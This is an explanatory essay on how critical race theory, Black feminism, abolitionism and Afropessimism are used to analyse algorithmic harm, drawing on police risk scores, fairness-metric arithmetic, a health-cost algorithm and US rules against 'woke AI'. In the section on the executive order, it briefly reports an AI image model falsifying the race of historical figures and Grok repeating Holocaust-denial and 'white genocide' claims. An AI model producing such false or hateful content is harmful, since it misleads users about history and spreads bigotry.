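# Critical race theory, Black feminism and abolitionist thought in the study of algorithms and anti-Black racism

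## What are critical race theory, Black feminism, Afropessimism and prison abolition?

Critical race theory, Black feminism, prison abolition and Afropessimism are four schools of thought about why racism against Black people persists. They developed mainly in the United States, in law schools, activist groups and universities, and they supply much of the theory in Black studies, the interdisciplinary study of Black life, history and thought. In recent years, researchers who study computing have used them to explain how algorithmic systems harm Black people. An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, classifies or predicts, together with the institution that acts on its output. Engineers and regulators often treat such harm as bias, meaning an error that better data or a better model would remove. Writers in all four schools think this view is too narrow, though for different reasons,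 which the example of a police risk score can illustrate.

### A police score and the records behind it

From 2012 to 2019 the Chicago Police Department used software to estimate who would shoot someone or be shot within the next 18 months. For most of that time the software produced the Strategic Subject List, which gave people scores of up to 500. One of the 153 people with the top score was a young man from North Lawndale, a largely Black neighbourhood on the West Side. The police had never arrested him for a violent crime or for possessing a gun. The *South Side Weekly*, whose reporting appears in The View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, traced his score to a second step in the calculation. This step adjusted people's scores according to their associations, including the records of anyone arrested with them.

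The Chicago Office of Inspector General gave a different account of the inputs. Its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists eight for the final version of the List: age at latest arrest, incidents as a shooting victim, incidents as a victim of assault or battery, the trend in a person's involvement in crime, gang affiliation, and arrests for weapons, violence and narcotics. That version no longer used co-arrests, although the training material still mentioned them. If both accounts concern the same version, at least one is incomplete.

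Race is not one of the score's inputs, but the department scored only people arrested in the previous four years (399,412 as of July 2018), so the scored population had the same demographic make-up as the city's arrests. A speeding driver could receive a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrest could not. Arrests counted even without a conviction. District commanders could use the score when choosing people for enhanced prosecution, and anyone who received a police warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested again.

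Chicago closed the programme on 1 November 2019, but similar scoring continues elsewhere. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International counted at least 33 UK police forces that had used predictive or risk-profiling systems, 11 of them to make predictions about individuals. Avon and Somerset Police, one of the 33, designed its Offender Management App to hold data on around 300,000 people in south-west England. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a 2026 investigation by Wilding and Burgess, follows John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol and remembers being stopped by police dozens of times as a mixed-race teenager. In early 2024, Pegram asked how the force was using his data. It refused to tell him, and confirmed that he was in the app only after he had hired solicitors. In 2025 it added that he had a profile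 but no score, because nothing had linked him to an offence in the past two years. The force's audit data from July 2025 indicate that the app's model identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and that one in four of the people it flags do not go on to offend.

Avon and Somerset Police defends its approach on its *Data science* page. It says its models use no protected characteristics (the UK legal term for traits such as race and sex), the score only aids professional judgement, and an officer makes the final decision.

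Software of this kind learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. Developers put each case in a row of a table. The columns hold facts about the person, such as age at latest arrest, and a final column holds the outcome, such as whether the person was in a shooting during the following 18 months. A program then searches for the rule that best reproduces the final column from the others. This is called machine learning because the program finds the rule instead of a person writing it. The rule may be a regression, which in its simplest form multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, or a decision tree, which applies a series of questions about the person. Avon and Somerset Police mainly use these two. Officers can then enter facts about a person whose outcome is still unknown, and the program returns a score.

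The rule can detect only what the records contain, as a case in Bristol shows. Police data scientists there built a model to find children at risk of sexual exploitation. A charity supplied anonymised data involving 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, so that the model could look for similar children. The model also used council and school records. Later the force wanted one model for five council areas, but it failed to reach data-sharing agreements with the other councils and used police records alone. Wilding and Burgess report that staff then complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than burglars. By June 2023 the council had stopped using the model.

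Arrest records raise a further problem because they reflect what the police did as well as what a suspect may have done. If officers arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood than in another for the same conduct, residents of the first will have more arrests on record. A rule that treats arrests as a sign of danger will then rate those residents as more dangerous, even if the data doesn't include race.

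Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers study how people use computing systems and how designers make them. They interview and observe users, and build and test prototypes. In Chicago, they could have studied how police used the dashboard of scores, which every sworn officer could open. One district commander told the inspectors that about 95% of scored people were gang members or associates, but the department's own data showed that 16.3% were confirmed members. Data ethics is the study of what people may rightly do with data, including whose consent they need, what they may infer and who is responsible for mistakes. In Bristol, the council and the police had pooled sensitive records through "legal gateways", which allow public bodies to share data without consent where their legal duties require it. Government reviewers objected in 2021 that "legality is not the same as legitimacy".

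Scholars in the four schools would raise further questions about such a score. A critical race theorist would ask how a rule that never mentions race can still sort people by race, and why the law tends to accept the omission as fairness. A Black feminist would look for the people the categories leave out; one Bristol worker said of criminally exploited girls that "they don't come up". An abolitionist would ask what else the $3.8 million in federal grants behind Chicago's models could have paid for, and whether anyone needed a list of dangerous people at all. An Afropessimist would doubt that changing the inputs could help, arguing that society exposes Black people to violence whatever they have done and that the score only reflects this.

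### Critical race theory

Critical race theory began among US legal scholars and activists in the 1970s, when the gains of the civil rights movement had stalled. Its central early figure was Derrick Bell, the first Black professor at Harvard Law School. After Bell left for Oregon, Harvard students demanded that the school hire a person of color to teach his course on race and American law. The school refused, and in 1981 the students organised their own course, in which a guest lecturer taught a chapter of Bell's textbook each week. Kimberlé Crenshaw, then a student, helped organise it, and Richard Delgado was one of the lecturers. Bell is best known for the thesis of interest convergence, that advances for Black people come mainly when they also serve white interests. Crenshaw later coined the term intersectionality. Delgado argued for using stories as a form of legal argument and, with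 Jean Stefancic, wrote the movement's first primer, *Critical race theory*.

The central claim of critical race theory concerns what the law counts as racism. In *Critical Race Theory*, Crenshaw, Gotanda and colleagues (1995) argue that US institutions in the 1960s and 1970s settled on defining racism as a deliberate act by a prejudiced person who departs from an otherwise fair procedure. The legal scholar Alan Freeman called this the "perpetrator perspective". Under it, employers and universities took down the "whites only" signs but often kept the same administrators and the same tests of merit, so long as those tests did not mention race. Any resulting inequality then looked like the outcome of fair competition.

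Critical race theorists use the term colour-blind racism for defending or continuing racial inequality through rules and arguments that leave race out. The concept is relevant to Avon and Somerset Police's defence that its models use no protected characteristics. A model without a race column may or may not treat groups differently, so the omission doesn't settle whether it discriminates. The force's own check only compared the average scores of white people and people of colour, and found no significant difference. The independent auditors who reviewed its data for WIRED said that monitoring ethnicity in this way does not test whether a model discriminates.

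Critical race theory has no creed, as Crenshaw and colleagues themselves insist. The list that HCI researchers now tend to use comes from Ogbonnaya-Ogburu, Smith and colleagues, in *Critical Race Theory for HCI*, a 2020 paper that picks out six recurring tenets:

1. **Racism is ordinary.** It runs through everyday institutions and practices, and people often pass it on without meaning to.
2. **Race is socially constructed.** People drew the categories and have redrawn them over time; biology does not supply them.
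3. **Identity is intersectional.** Each person has several overlapping identities, and the overlap creates circumstances of its own.
4. **Interests must converge.** People with power rarely give any of it up unless the change benefits them too.
5. **Liberalism can hinder progress.** A commitment to colour-blindness rules out race-conscious remedies, and attention to abstract principle can crowd out attention to what happens in practice.
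6. **Storytelling carries knowledge.** People who live with racism know things about it that others do not, and their accounts can displace the dominant ones.

These tenets are different kinds of claims. The social construction of race has wide support well outside critical race theory. Interest convergence is a historical generalisation that is hard to disprove, because almost any reform can be found to have benefited the powerful in some way after the event. The tenet about storytelling concerns method. A story can show that something happens and what it is like, but not how often it happens. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues also confine themselves to the United States, so applying the tenets to other countries requires further argument.

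### Black feminism

Black feminists trace their tradition to nineteenth-century activists such as Sojourner Truth and Harriet Tubman. Its best-known modern text is the Combahee River Collective's *A Black Feminist Statement* (1977). The Collective, a Boston group that had met since 1974, took its name from a military action Tubman led in 1863. Many of its members had worked in the civil rights, Black nationalist and Black Panther movements, and had found that those movements sidelined women and that white feminists sidelined Black women. They concluded that the major systems of oppression interlock, and that some harms are "neither solely racial nor solely sexual". Their example was the rape of Black women by white men as a weapon of political repression, which an analysis of race or sex alone would misdescribe.

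They also drew the political conclusion that if Black women were free, everyone else would have to be free, since Black women's freedom would require the end of every system that oppresses anyone. This does not strictly follow, because some groups suffer wrongs that Black women as such do not, but it has long been used as a rule of thumb for where to look first. Crenshaw brought a similar insight into discrimination law in 1989 and called it intersectionality. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used the term "matrix of domination" for the way interlocking systems of power are organised in a particular society. She also argued that Black women's everyday experience is a source of knowledge about that society.

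### Prison abolition

Prison abolition is the movement to end imprisonment and policing and to build other ways of preventing and answering harm. Its central idea goes back to the historian and sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who coined the phrase "abolition democracy" in *Black Reconstruction* (1935). Obst (2022) explains in *Revolution of Thought and Action* that Du Bois meant both a political movement and a democratic ideal, and that later writers such as Angela Davis and the legal scholar Allegra McLeod use the phrase for the task of both dismantling old hierarchies and building new institutions in their place. On this reading, the United States ended legal slavery but did not build the new institutions.

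Davis (2003), in *Are Prisons Obsolete?*, argues that prisons now look as permanent as slavery and segregation once did. Davis proposes schools, free health care and a justice system based on reparation and reconciliation as alternatives, and rejects "prisonlike substitutes" such as house arrest with an electronic bracelet. *Golden Gulag* (2007), by the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, explains California's prison boom as the state's way of using surplus land, labour, capital and government capacity. It defines racism by its effect, as the production of unequal exposure to early death. This definition does not require intent, so a risk score could count as racist even if everyone who built it meant well.

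### Afropessimism and Sylvia Wynter

The sociologist Orlando Patterson compared slave-holding societies across history in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) and found that they shared forced labour less than they shared social death, the slave's exclusion from recognised kinship, honour and standing. In *Lose Your Mother* (2007), the scholar Saidiya Hartman used the "afterlife of slavery" to mean the poverty, imprisonment, poorer health care and earlier deaths that still result from slavery. Frank Wilderson and Jared Sexton built the stronger doctrine of Afropessimism partly on these ideas. They hold that modern society defines the human in opposition to Blackness, so Black people are still socially dead, whether or not anyone legally owns them.

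*Ontology, Experience, and Social Death*, O'Donnell's critical essay on Wilderson's book *Afropessimism* (2020), divides social death into three parts: unprovoked violence, the loss of any secure claim to family, and constant contempt. Wilderson treats social death as a matter of ontology, the study of what exists and what it is to exist, and therefore as something that politics cannot fix. Sexton adds that Afropessimists do not deny that Black social life exists, only that civil society has a place for it.

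Readers often group the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter with the Afropessimists, and she shares their premise that the modern West built its idea of the human by excluding Black people. She calls this idea Man, a Western bourgeois model of a person that is treated as if it represented all of humanity. But Wynter holds that people made this model and can make another, a possibility that Wilderson rules out.

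### Where the schools disagree

Critical race theorists criticize civil rights law, but most of them still practise, teach and argue law because they believe it can do some good. Crenshaw and colleagues call the ban on explicit exclusion a decidedly progressive moment, and Cornel West's foreword to their collection describes the movement as a "gasp of emancipatory hope" that law can serve liberation. Bell was more pessimistic and by 1992 was calling racism permanent. This puts him closer than his students to Wilderson, who thinks no legal victory addresses the underlying problem. Abolitionists also go to court, usually to get people out of prison or to stop a prison being built, but they put little faith in punishing racists.

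The schools disagree about reform both with one another and internally. The political theorist Joy James calls Black feminists liberal if they accept the legitimacy of state and police power and want it to be more humane, and radical if they trace oppression to capitalism and to the state that enforces it. The Combahee River Collective is radical in this sense. The disagreement affects how one judges proposals like those of the Chicago Office of Inspector General, which advised any force that tries such scoring again to clean its data, train its officers and treat arrests differently from convictions. Those steps would have spared some people an undeserved score. They would also have made the list sounder and easier to defend, which an abolitionist would consider a drawback.

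The deepest disagreement is over whether anti-Blackness, racism directed specifically at Black people, differs in kind from other racism. The Collective saw oppressions as interlocking and gave none priority, whereas Wilderson denies that they are comparable. In *A Stethoscope to the World*, Fermin explains Wilderson's reasoning with the example of the worker and the capitalist, who fight over the length of the working day but recognise each other as parties to the fight. The master does not recognise the slave in this way, so they have nothing to negotiate. Fermin also notes that this is far from Patterson's view that social death could end.

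O'Donnell finds the claim "almost certainly false". He argues that even if all Black people occupied one position in society, it would not follow that their experiences were fundamentally alike. A tenured professor and a nearly homeless salesman both have to work for a living, but they do not live the same life. He also thinks Wilderson treats the point as an axiom and hardly argues for it. That objection to the argument seems right, but it does not rule out a weaker claim, which O'Donnell calls uncontroversial, that Black people are especially vulnerable to certain harms. Most research on race and algorithms needs only this weaker claim.

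## How has critical race theory been used to study technology and its designers?

Before 2020, human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers seldom wrote about race and almost never used critical race theory. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues searched the proceedings of CHI, the field's main conference, and found 120 papers out of more than 14,000 that mentioned racial bias, discrimination or prejudice. At most nine contained the phrase "critical race", always in passing. Their own paper applies the theory both to the systems HCI researchers study and to the researchers themselves.

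### From law to computing

Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues apply the tenet that racism is ordinary to everyday products. Some of their examples made the news. In 2010, some Nikon cameras responded to Asian faces with a message asking whether someone had blinked. In 2016, a Google image search for "three Black teenagers" returned police mugshots, while the same search for white teenagers returned smiling children. The press treated such cases as lapses. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues reject that reading and point to incidents too small to report, such as a pupil looking for holiday pictures for a school presentation and finding only white people in them. They conclude that racism affects every online search and every Amazon purchase in some way, because the groups with the most power over these products are not inclusive enough. Their examples don't support so broad a claim. A shortage of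 Black engineers is a reason to expect faults in a product, but finding them still requires testing the product.

They treat the social construction of race and intersectionality more briefly, mainly through personal stories. One author recalls her first meeting with an HCI lab as an undergraduate, when a postdoc guessed aloud at her ancestry and told her the true answer didn't make sense. He was assessing a young woman's looks to fit her into racial categories that people had invented.

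Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues apply critical race theory's critique of liberalism to colour-blind design. HCI has long had methods, such as universal design, for making products that work for everyone. They think these methods accommodate many kinds of user but do little about disadvantages that particular groups have accumulated over time. They acknowledge that critical race theorists have recently softened their criticism of liberalism, because white supremacists have begun to borrow the arguments for race-conscious policy. But they still think the harsher criticism fits the technology industry.

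In one story, two co-authors, a doctoral student and her adviser, describe their own lapse into colour-blindness. The student was writing up a study of people who had come out of prison, most of them African American. She wanted to explain why US prisons hold so many Black people, but feared that mentioning race would feed the stereotype of the Black criminal. Her adviser recommended a "race-blind" paper, on the grounds that space was short and educated readers would know the history. In a separate account, the adviser admits that the real reason was the deadline. Neither of them meant any harm, but under a page limit and a deadline they left the history out of the finished paper, even the footnotes.

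The authors recommend that teams studying a marginalised group include some of its members. They want writers to imagine how minority readers would receive their work, and to say when their data lack diversity. Reviewers should ask whether a paper would reduce racial disparities, and might learn relevant details of an author's background, but not the author's name. Senior researchers should recruit and train minority students, and SIGCHI, the field's professional body, should regularly count its leaders, authors and conference attendees by race.

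They made one such count of the CHI Academy, whose members the field honours for their contributions. Of its 133 members at the time, 124 (93%) appeared to be white, five East Asian, two South Asian, two Latinx and none Black. The authors judged this from websites and CVs, a method they do not advocate for determining race in general, and they accept that members might describe themselves differently. Such mistakes could change how a few people were classified but would hardly affect the overall result. The count does not establish the cause, because an honour for a career's work partly reflects who entered the field decades earlier. Only a comparison with other senior researchers would show whether the selection itself was unfair. The authors respond that HCI professors choose and train their own successors, so they can't blame anyone else for the supply of candidates.

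### Interest convergence

Derrick Bell set out the thesis of interest convergence in a 1980 *Harvard Law Review* article on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. Black families had fought school segregation in the courts for a century, mostly without success. Bell argued that this changed because white policymakers had acquired their own reasons to end it. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia and Africa, where segregation embarrassed it. Black veterans had come home from a war fought in the name of freedom and might turn against a country that denied it to them. Some white people also saw that segregation was holding back industry in the South. Bell explained the Supreme Court's retreat in the 1970s by arguing that the courts' support for integration weakened when these interests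 did.

The legal historian Mary Dudziak later found support for the Cold War part of this account in government archives. The Justice Department's brief in *Brown* quoted the secretary of state on the harm that discrimination did to US foreign relations. So officials did use the argument, though it is harder to show that it influenced the justices.

Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues see the same pattern in corporate diversity programmes. In 2014 Google published figures on its employees' race for the first time, showing that its US workforce was 2% Black and 3% Hispanic. Commentators praised the company's openness, and its head of personnel later left and raised $40 million for his own company. By 2018 the Black and Hispanic shares had risen by only about half a percentage point. This is a looser idea than Bell's, which explained why Black people sometimes make gains. At Google, Black employees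 gained almost nothing while other people got the credit.

If Bell's stricter version is right, it should show in companies' fairness programmes, the teams and tests they use to look for unequal results in their products. A company will repair a fault that loses it customers, such as a voice assistant that misunderstands Black speakers. It will be much slower to repair a tenant-screening score that wrongly marks down Black applicants, because its customers are landlords and the error harms the applicants. Anyone with access to companies' repair records could check this.

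The historical thesis is harder to test. Justin Driver, a law professor who published a long critique of it in 2011, objects that it lumps together white people whose interests differ. To make it testable, one would have to specify in advance what counts as a gain or a loss. Evidence against it would then be a concession that white decision-makers made voluntarily, expecting to lose by it, and maintained after the losses came. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a plausible example. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. A defender of Bell could fairly reply that his thesis concerns the United States. They could also reply that Britain gained moral prestige, but if prestige counts as an interest, no reform could count as evidence against the thesis.

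The recent retreat from diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes is a more current test of Bell's thesis, which predicts that companies will drop such programmes once they no longer benefit from them. Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*, name Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Accenture as former leaders in DEI that have since reduced or renamed their programmes. But a sincere company might also cut its programmes if it feared the government, so the retreat alone is weak evidence about motives. Organisations that kept their programmes when doing so caused them difficulty are more informative. Code4Lib, a group of library programmers, had planned to hold its 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University. The university withdrew because it thought the group's diversity scholarship raised legal problems, and the organisers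 moved the conference and kept the scholarship. One small group cannot refute a thesis about how a society's majority behaves, but its choice is evidence against treating the thesis as a law without exceptions.

### The New Jim Code

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin gives more attention to the products themselves. In *Race After Technology* (2019), she coined the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the US South and Michelle Alexander's book on mass imprisonment, *The New Jim Crow*. The term describes technologies that reproduce existing racial inequality but that people promote or see as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of the past. That reputation matters because people are less likely to challenge a decision they believe a neutral machine has made.

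Benjamin describes four forms, roughly from the most obvious to the hardest to notice. The most obvious is engineered inequity, in which a technology amplifies social hierarchies. Benjamin's example is Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by software. Thousands of people from around the world sent in photographs, but nearly all of the 44 winners were white and only one had dark skin.

Default discrimination arises when designers ignore social divisions and build around their own assumptions. The voice in Google Maps once directed a driver to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard" because it read the X in Malcolm X's name as a Roman numeral. The error did little harm and an engineer could fix it quickly, but Benjamin uses it as a small sign of whose knowledge the designers had drawn on.

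In coded exposure, a technology makes people hard to see or exposes them to too much scrutiny. Photographic film had long rendered dark skin badly. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, which improved photographs of people with dark skin. This did not benefit Black South Africans, because the government used the company's equipment to make the passbooks with which it controlled their movements under apartheid.

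Technological benevolence covers products that people offer as remedies for discrimination or other social harm. For example, officials and companies present the electronic ankle monitor as a humane alternative to jail. Benjamin, whose proposals are abolitionist, objects that the monitor turns the wearer's home into a place of confinement and that the wearer often has to pay for it.

These forms overlap. Beauty AI's makers did not intend to favour white faces, and they blamed a shortage of other faces in their training data, which sounds more like default discrimination. The scheme is therefore a poor classification of causes. It is more useful as a warning about repairs, since Polaroid's flash button fixed one form of harm and contributed to another. The comparison with Jim Crow is also limited. Those laws often named race openly, so anyone could read them and see what they did, whereas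 someone usually has to measure the results of software before they can say that it reproduces inequality.

### Are stories evidence?

Critical race theorists often argue through stories, a method that other law professors criticized long before HCI researchers adopted it. In *Telling Stories Out of School* (1993), Daniel Farber and Suzanna Sherry argued that a story offered as fact should be accurate, and that it should also be typical if the author generalizes from it. They also wanted analysis alongside the story, because a story can move readers without showing them what follows from it. Randall Kennedy, a Black professor at Harvard Law School, had made a related objection in *Racial Critiques of Legal Academia* (1989). He doubted that minority scholars share a distinctive perspective, given how much they disagree with one another, and denied that an author's race should add to the authority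 of the work. He also thought that Bell, Delgado and others had not proved their claim that white academics unfairly neglected minority scholarship.

One of the stories that Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues tell is open to this criticism. An Asian researcher shared the driving with a Black colleague on trips to a research site about an hour away. The researcher regularly drove up to 10% over the speed limit, and the colleague sometimes remarked on it. The researcher later wondered whether the colleague kept within the limit for fear of the police, given that African Americans are about twice as likely as white people to die of police violence. If so, the colleague might lose 15 minutes a trip when she travelled alone, which could add up to weeks of lost research. The statistic about police violence is relevant, but the explanation of the colleague's motives is conjecture. The researcher doesn't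 report asking her, and she may simply have disliked speeding. The 15-minute estimate is also high, since driving at the limit instead of 10% above it adds about six minutes to an hour's drive.

Delgado replied to Farber and Sherry in 1993. Part of the case for storytelling is that the majority has stories too, such as the one in which universities hire the best candidate, and few people ask whether those are typical. A story from someone outside the majority can show that an apparently neutral account was only one way of seeing things. It is also harder for some people than for others to verify their stories. Patricia Williams, a Black law professor, wrote about a white shop assistant in New York who refused to let her into a Benetton store. Only the assistant could have confirmed her account. When Williams submitted the story to a law review, the editors cut the shop's name because they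 could not verify what had happened, and then cut her race, without which the story made no sense.

How much a story proves depends on the claim it is meant to support. The adviser's confession is good evidence that colour-blindness can come from haste, though not that it often does, because the confession goes against the adviser's own interest and the other person involved tells the same story. Stories can also suggest things to test. Another author, a Black woman, and a white colleague both interviewed homeless young people for a study. The participants, most of them Black, tended to give the Black interviewer longer answers. She says it is hard to attribute this to race, since two interviewers differ in many ways. A larger study could assign interviewers at random and measure the length of the answers.

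The same story helps with Kennedy's objection. The white interviewer said that she didn't understand some of the young people's remarks, while her colleague recognised the slang and could interpret it. The colleague's background had given her knowledge that the study needed. This is a better argument for having such people on the team than for telling reviewers about an author's background, because a reader could see the benefit in the analysis without knowing who wrote it.

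### The order against "woke AI"

Critical race theory also has opponents in government. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy and said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes DEI as "an existential threat to reliable AI" and counts the "incorporation" of critical race theory, intersectionality and systemic racism into AI as part of DEI.

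The binding part of the order is narrower and does not mention critical race theory. Agencies may buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms pays to remove the model. The order does not regulate sales to private customers or stop a model from explaining critical race theory to someone who asks.

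It also does not define critical race theory or explain how to detect the theory in a model. Its most persuasive example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope when users asked for pictures. Those pictures were false, and the complaint was fair. But critical race theorists want people to examine the history of race more closely, and a picture of racially mixed Founding Fathers hides that history. The fault is closer to what Benjamin calls technological benevolence than to critical race theory.

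Agencies have since turned the order into contract terms. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, user guides and a way for users to report violations. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their own policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It restates the neutrality principle but omits the order's reference to DEI and does not mention critical race theory.

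Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thinks enforcement is weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that many existing contracts may escape review. Her organisation and others had complained to OMB that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, had repeated Holocaust-denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. By March 2026 the government had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to that complaint, but if her account is right, officials have not applied the neutrality rule evenly.

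The wording softened again in the autumn. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had drafted a contract clause on AI, and companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual, but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon stayed closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that supplies template contract language and calls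 compliance with the White House directives mandatory.

### Cuts to research

The government began cutting research grants before it issued the order on AI, based on orders against DEI that Trump signed in January 2025. In April, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of US computing research, cancelled around 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By September it had cancelled more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, and a judge declined to halt the cuts while scientists challenged them (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn*). One cancelled project was about using AI tools to reduce bias in medical information (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Federal science cuts roil university labs*). Another would have recruited and trained computer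 science teachers from underrepresented groups in California (Education Week, 2025). The totals also include work on subjects such as deepfakes and internet censorship, so they do not measure how much research on race and algorithms was lost.

Hyrynsalmi and colleagues report that NSF abruptly withdrew two grants from GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work badly for some groups of users, a few weeks after approving one of the project's annual reports. They also report that the editor of a US-based journal asked European researchers to tone down a paper on DEI in software engineering, for example by changing "ensuring diversity" to "ensuring accuracy". The editor cited an executive order, but it concerned government programmes and gave no power over what journals publish. The researchers refused and published the paper outside the United States.

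Hyrynsalmi and colleagues also report that software engineering publications related to DEI fell by about 10%, from about 36,700 in 2024 to 33,000 in 2025. They took these figures from Google Scholar, whose totals are rough estimates, and the 2025 total may rise as it adds more papers. The fall is at least consistent with researchers avoiding the subject.

The courts have since reversed some of the cuts. In May 2026 a judge found that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, had terminated grants unlawfully. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) also reports that DOGE staff had described using ChatGPT and DEI keywords to make the cuts. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal against orders to restore roughly a billion dollars in grants to University of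 California researchers, according to LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

In December 2025, the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, introduced software that reportedly checks new grant applications for at least 235 terms. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026), a study of the agency's grant reviews, quotes a lawsuit alleging that the agency built the tool from words that appeared often in the grants it terminated in 2025.

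## What do measures of algorithmic fairness miss about race?

Computer scientists usually test a score for racial bias with a fairness measure, a statistical condition that compares the score's results across groups. The simplest, demographic parity, requires the score to flag the same share of each group. Avon and Somerset Police's comparison of average scores was a rough version of this. Two other measures also consider what happened after the prediction. A score has equal predictive value if its warnings come true equally often in every group. It has equal false positive rates if, among people who never do what it warns about, it flags the same share of each group.

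These last two measures were central to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica analysed records from Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants were more likely to receive a false high score and white defendants a false low one, as Watson-Daniels (2024) recounts in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, reanalysed the data and defended the score by arguing that it had equal predictive value, which can be true even when the errors differ by race as ProPublica found.

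### How the two measures conflict

Suppose the police re-arrest 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 people in group B. In each group, a score flags 70% of the people who are re-arrested (its sensitivity), and 70% of the people it flags are re-arrested (its predictive value).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Not re-arrested | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged and re-arrested | 350 | 140 |
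| Flagged but not re-arrested | 150 | 60 |
| Predictive value | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in A who avoids re-arrest is four times as likely to receive one. The gap follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is a group's re-arrest rate, then

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

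With sensitivity and predictive value both at 70%, everything before the last term comes to 0.3 in each group. The last term, the odds of re-arrest, is 1 in A and 0.25 in B. The gap can appear even if the score does not include race or treat anyone differently because of it.

One way to close the gap is to raise B's false positive rate to 30% at the same sensitivity, but the score would then flag 240 people in B who avoid re-arrest, and only 37% of its flags there would be right. It could instead equalise both measures by flagging just 17.5% of the re-arrested people in A, but it would then miss most of them. Researchers have proved more generally that an imperfect score cannot satisfy all the common measures at once when groups have different rates of the outcome. Someone therefore has to choose between the measures, and the choice depends on which mistake matters more.

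### What arrest records leave out

The example so far takes the re-arrest rates of 50% and 20% as given. Now suppose half of each group reoffends, and the police catch every reoffender in A but only 40% of those in B. The records will again show 500 re-arrests in A and 200 in B. Every number in the table stays the same, but 300 of the 800 people in B without a re-arrest did reoffend.

The score now looks much worse. Even if all 60 people it seemed to flag wrongly in B were among those 300 people, it would have flagged only 200 of B's 500 reoffenders, compared with 350 of A's 500. It flags people in A two and a half times as often, although the two groups behave identically. This can happen even if the police miss some reoffenders in A. The records would be the same if 62.5% of each group reoffended and the police caught 80% of reoffenders in A and 32% in B.

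No fairness measure calculated from these records can distinguish equal from unequal offending, because the records are identical in both cases. That would take outside evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed. Watson-Daniels considers re-arrest, when used as a stand-in for reoffending, one of the clearest cases of flawed data in the field, since US police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. How much of a particular gap comes from policing is still an empirical question, and the answer may differ between murder and drug possession, which the police mostly find by looking for it.

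### When cost stands in for illness

In health care, researchers have been able to compare a convenient record with what it was meant to represent. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes were for patients with complex medical needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

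Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

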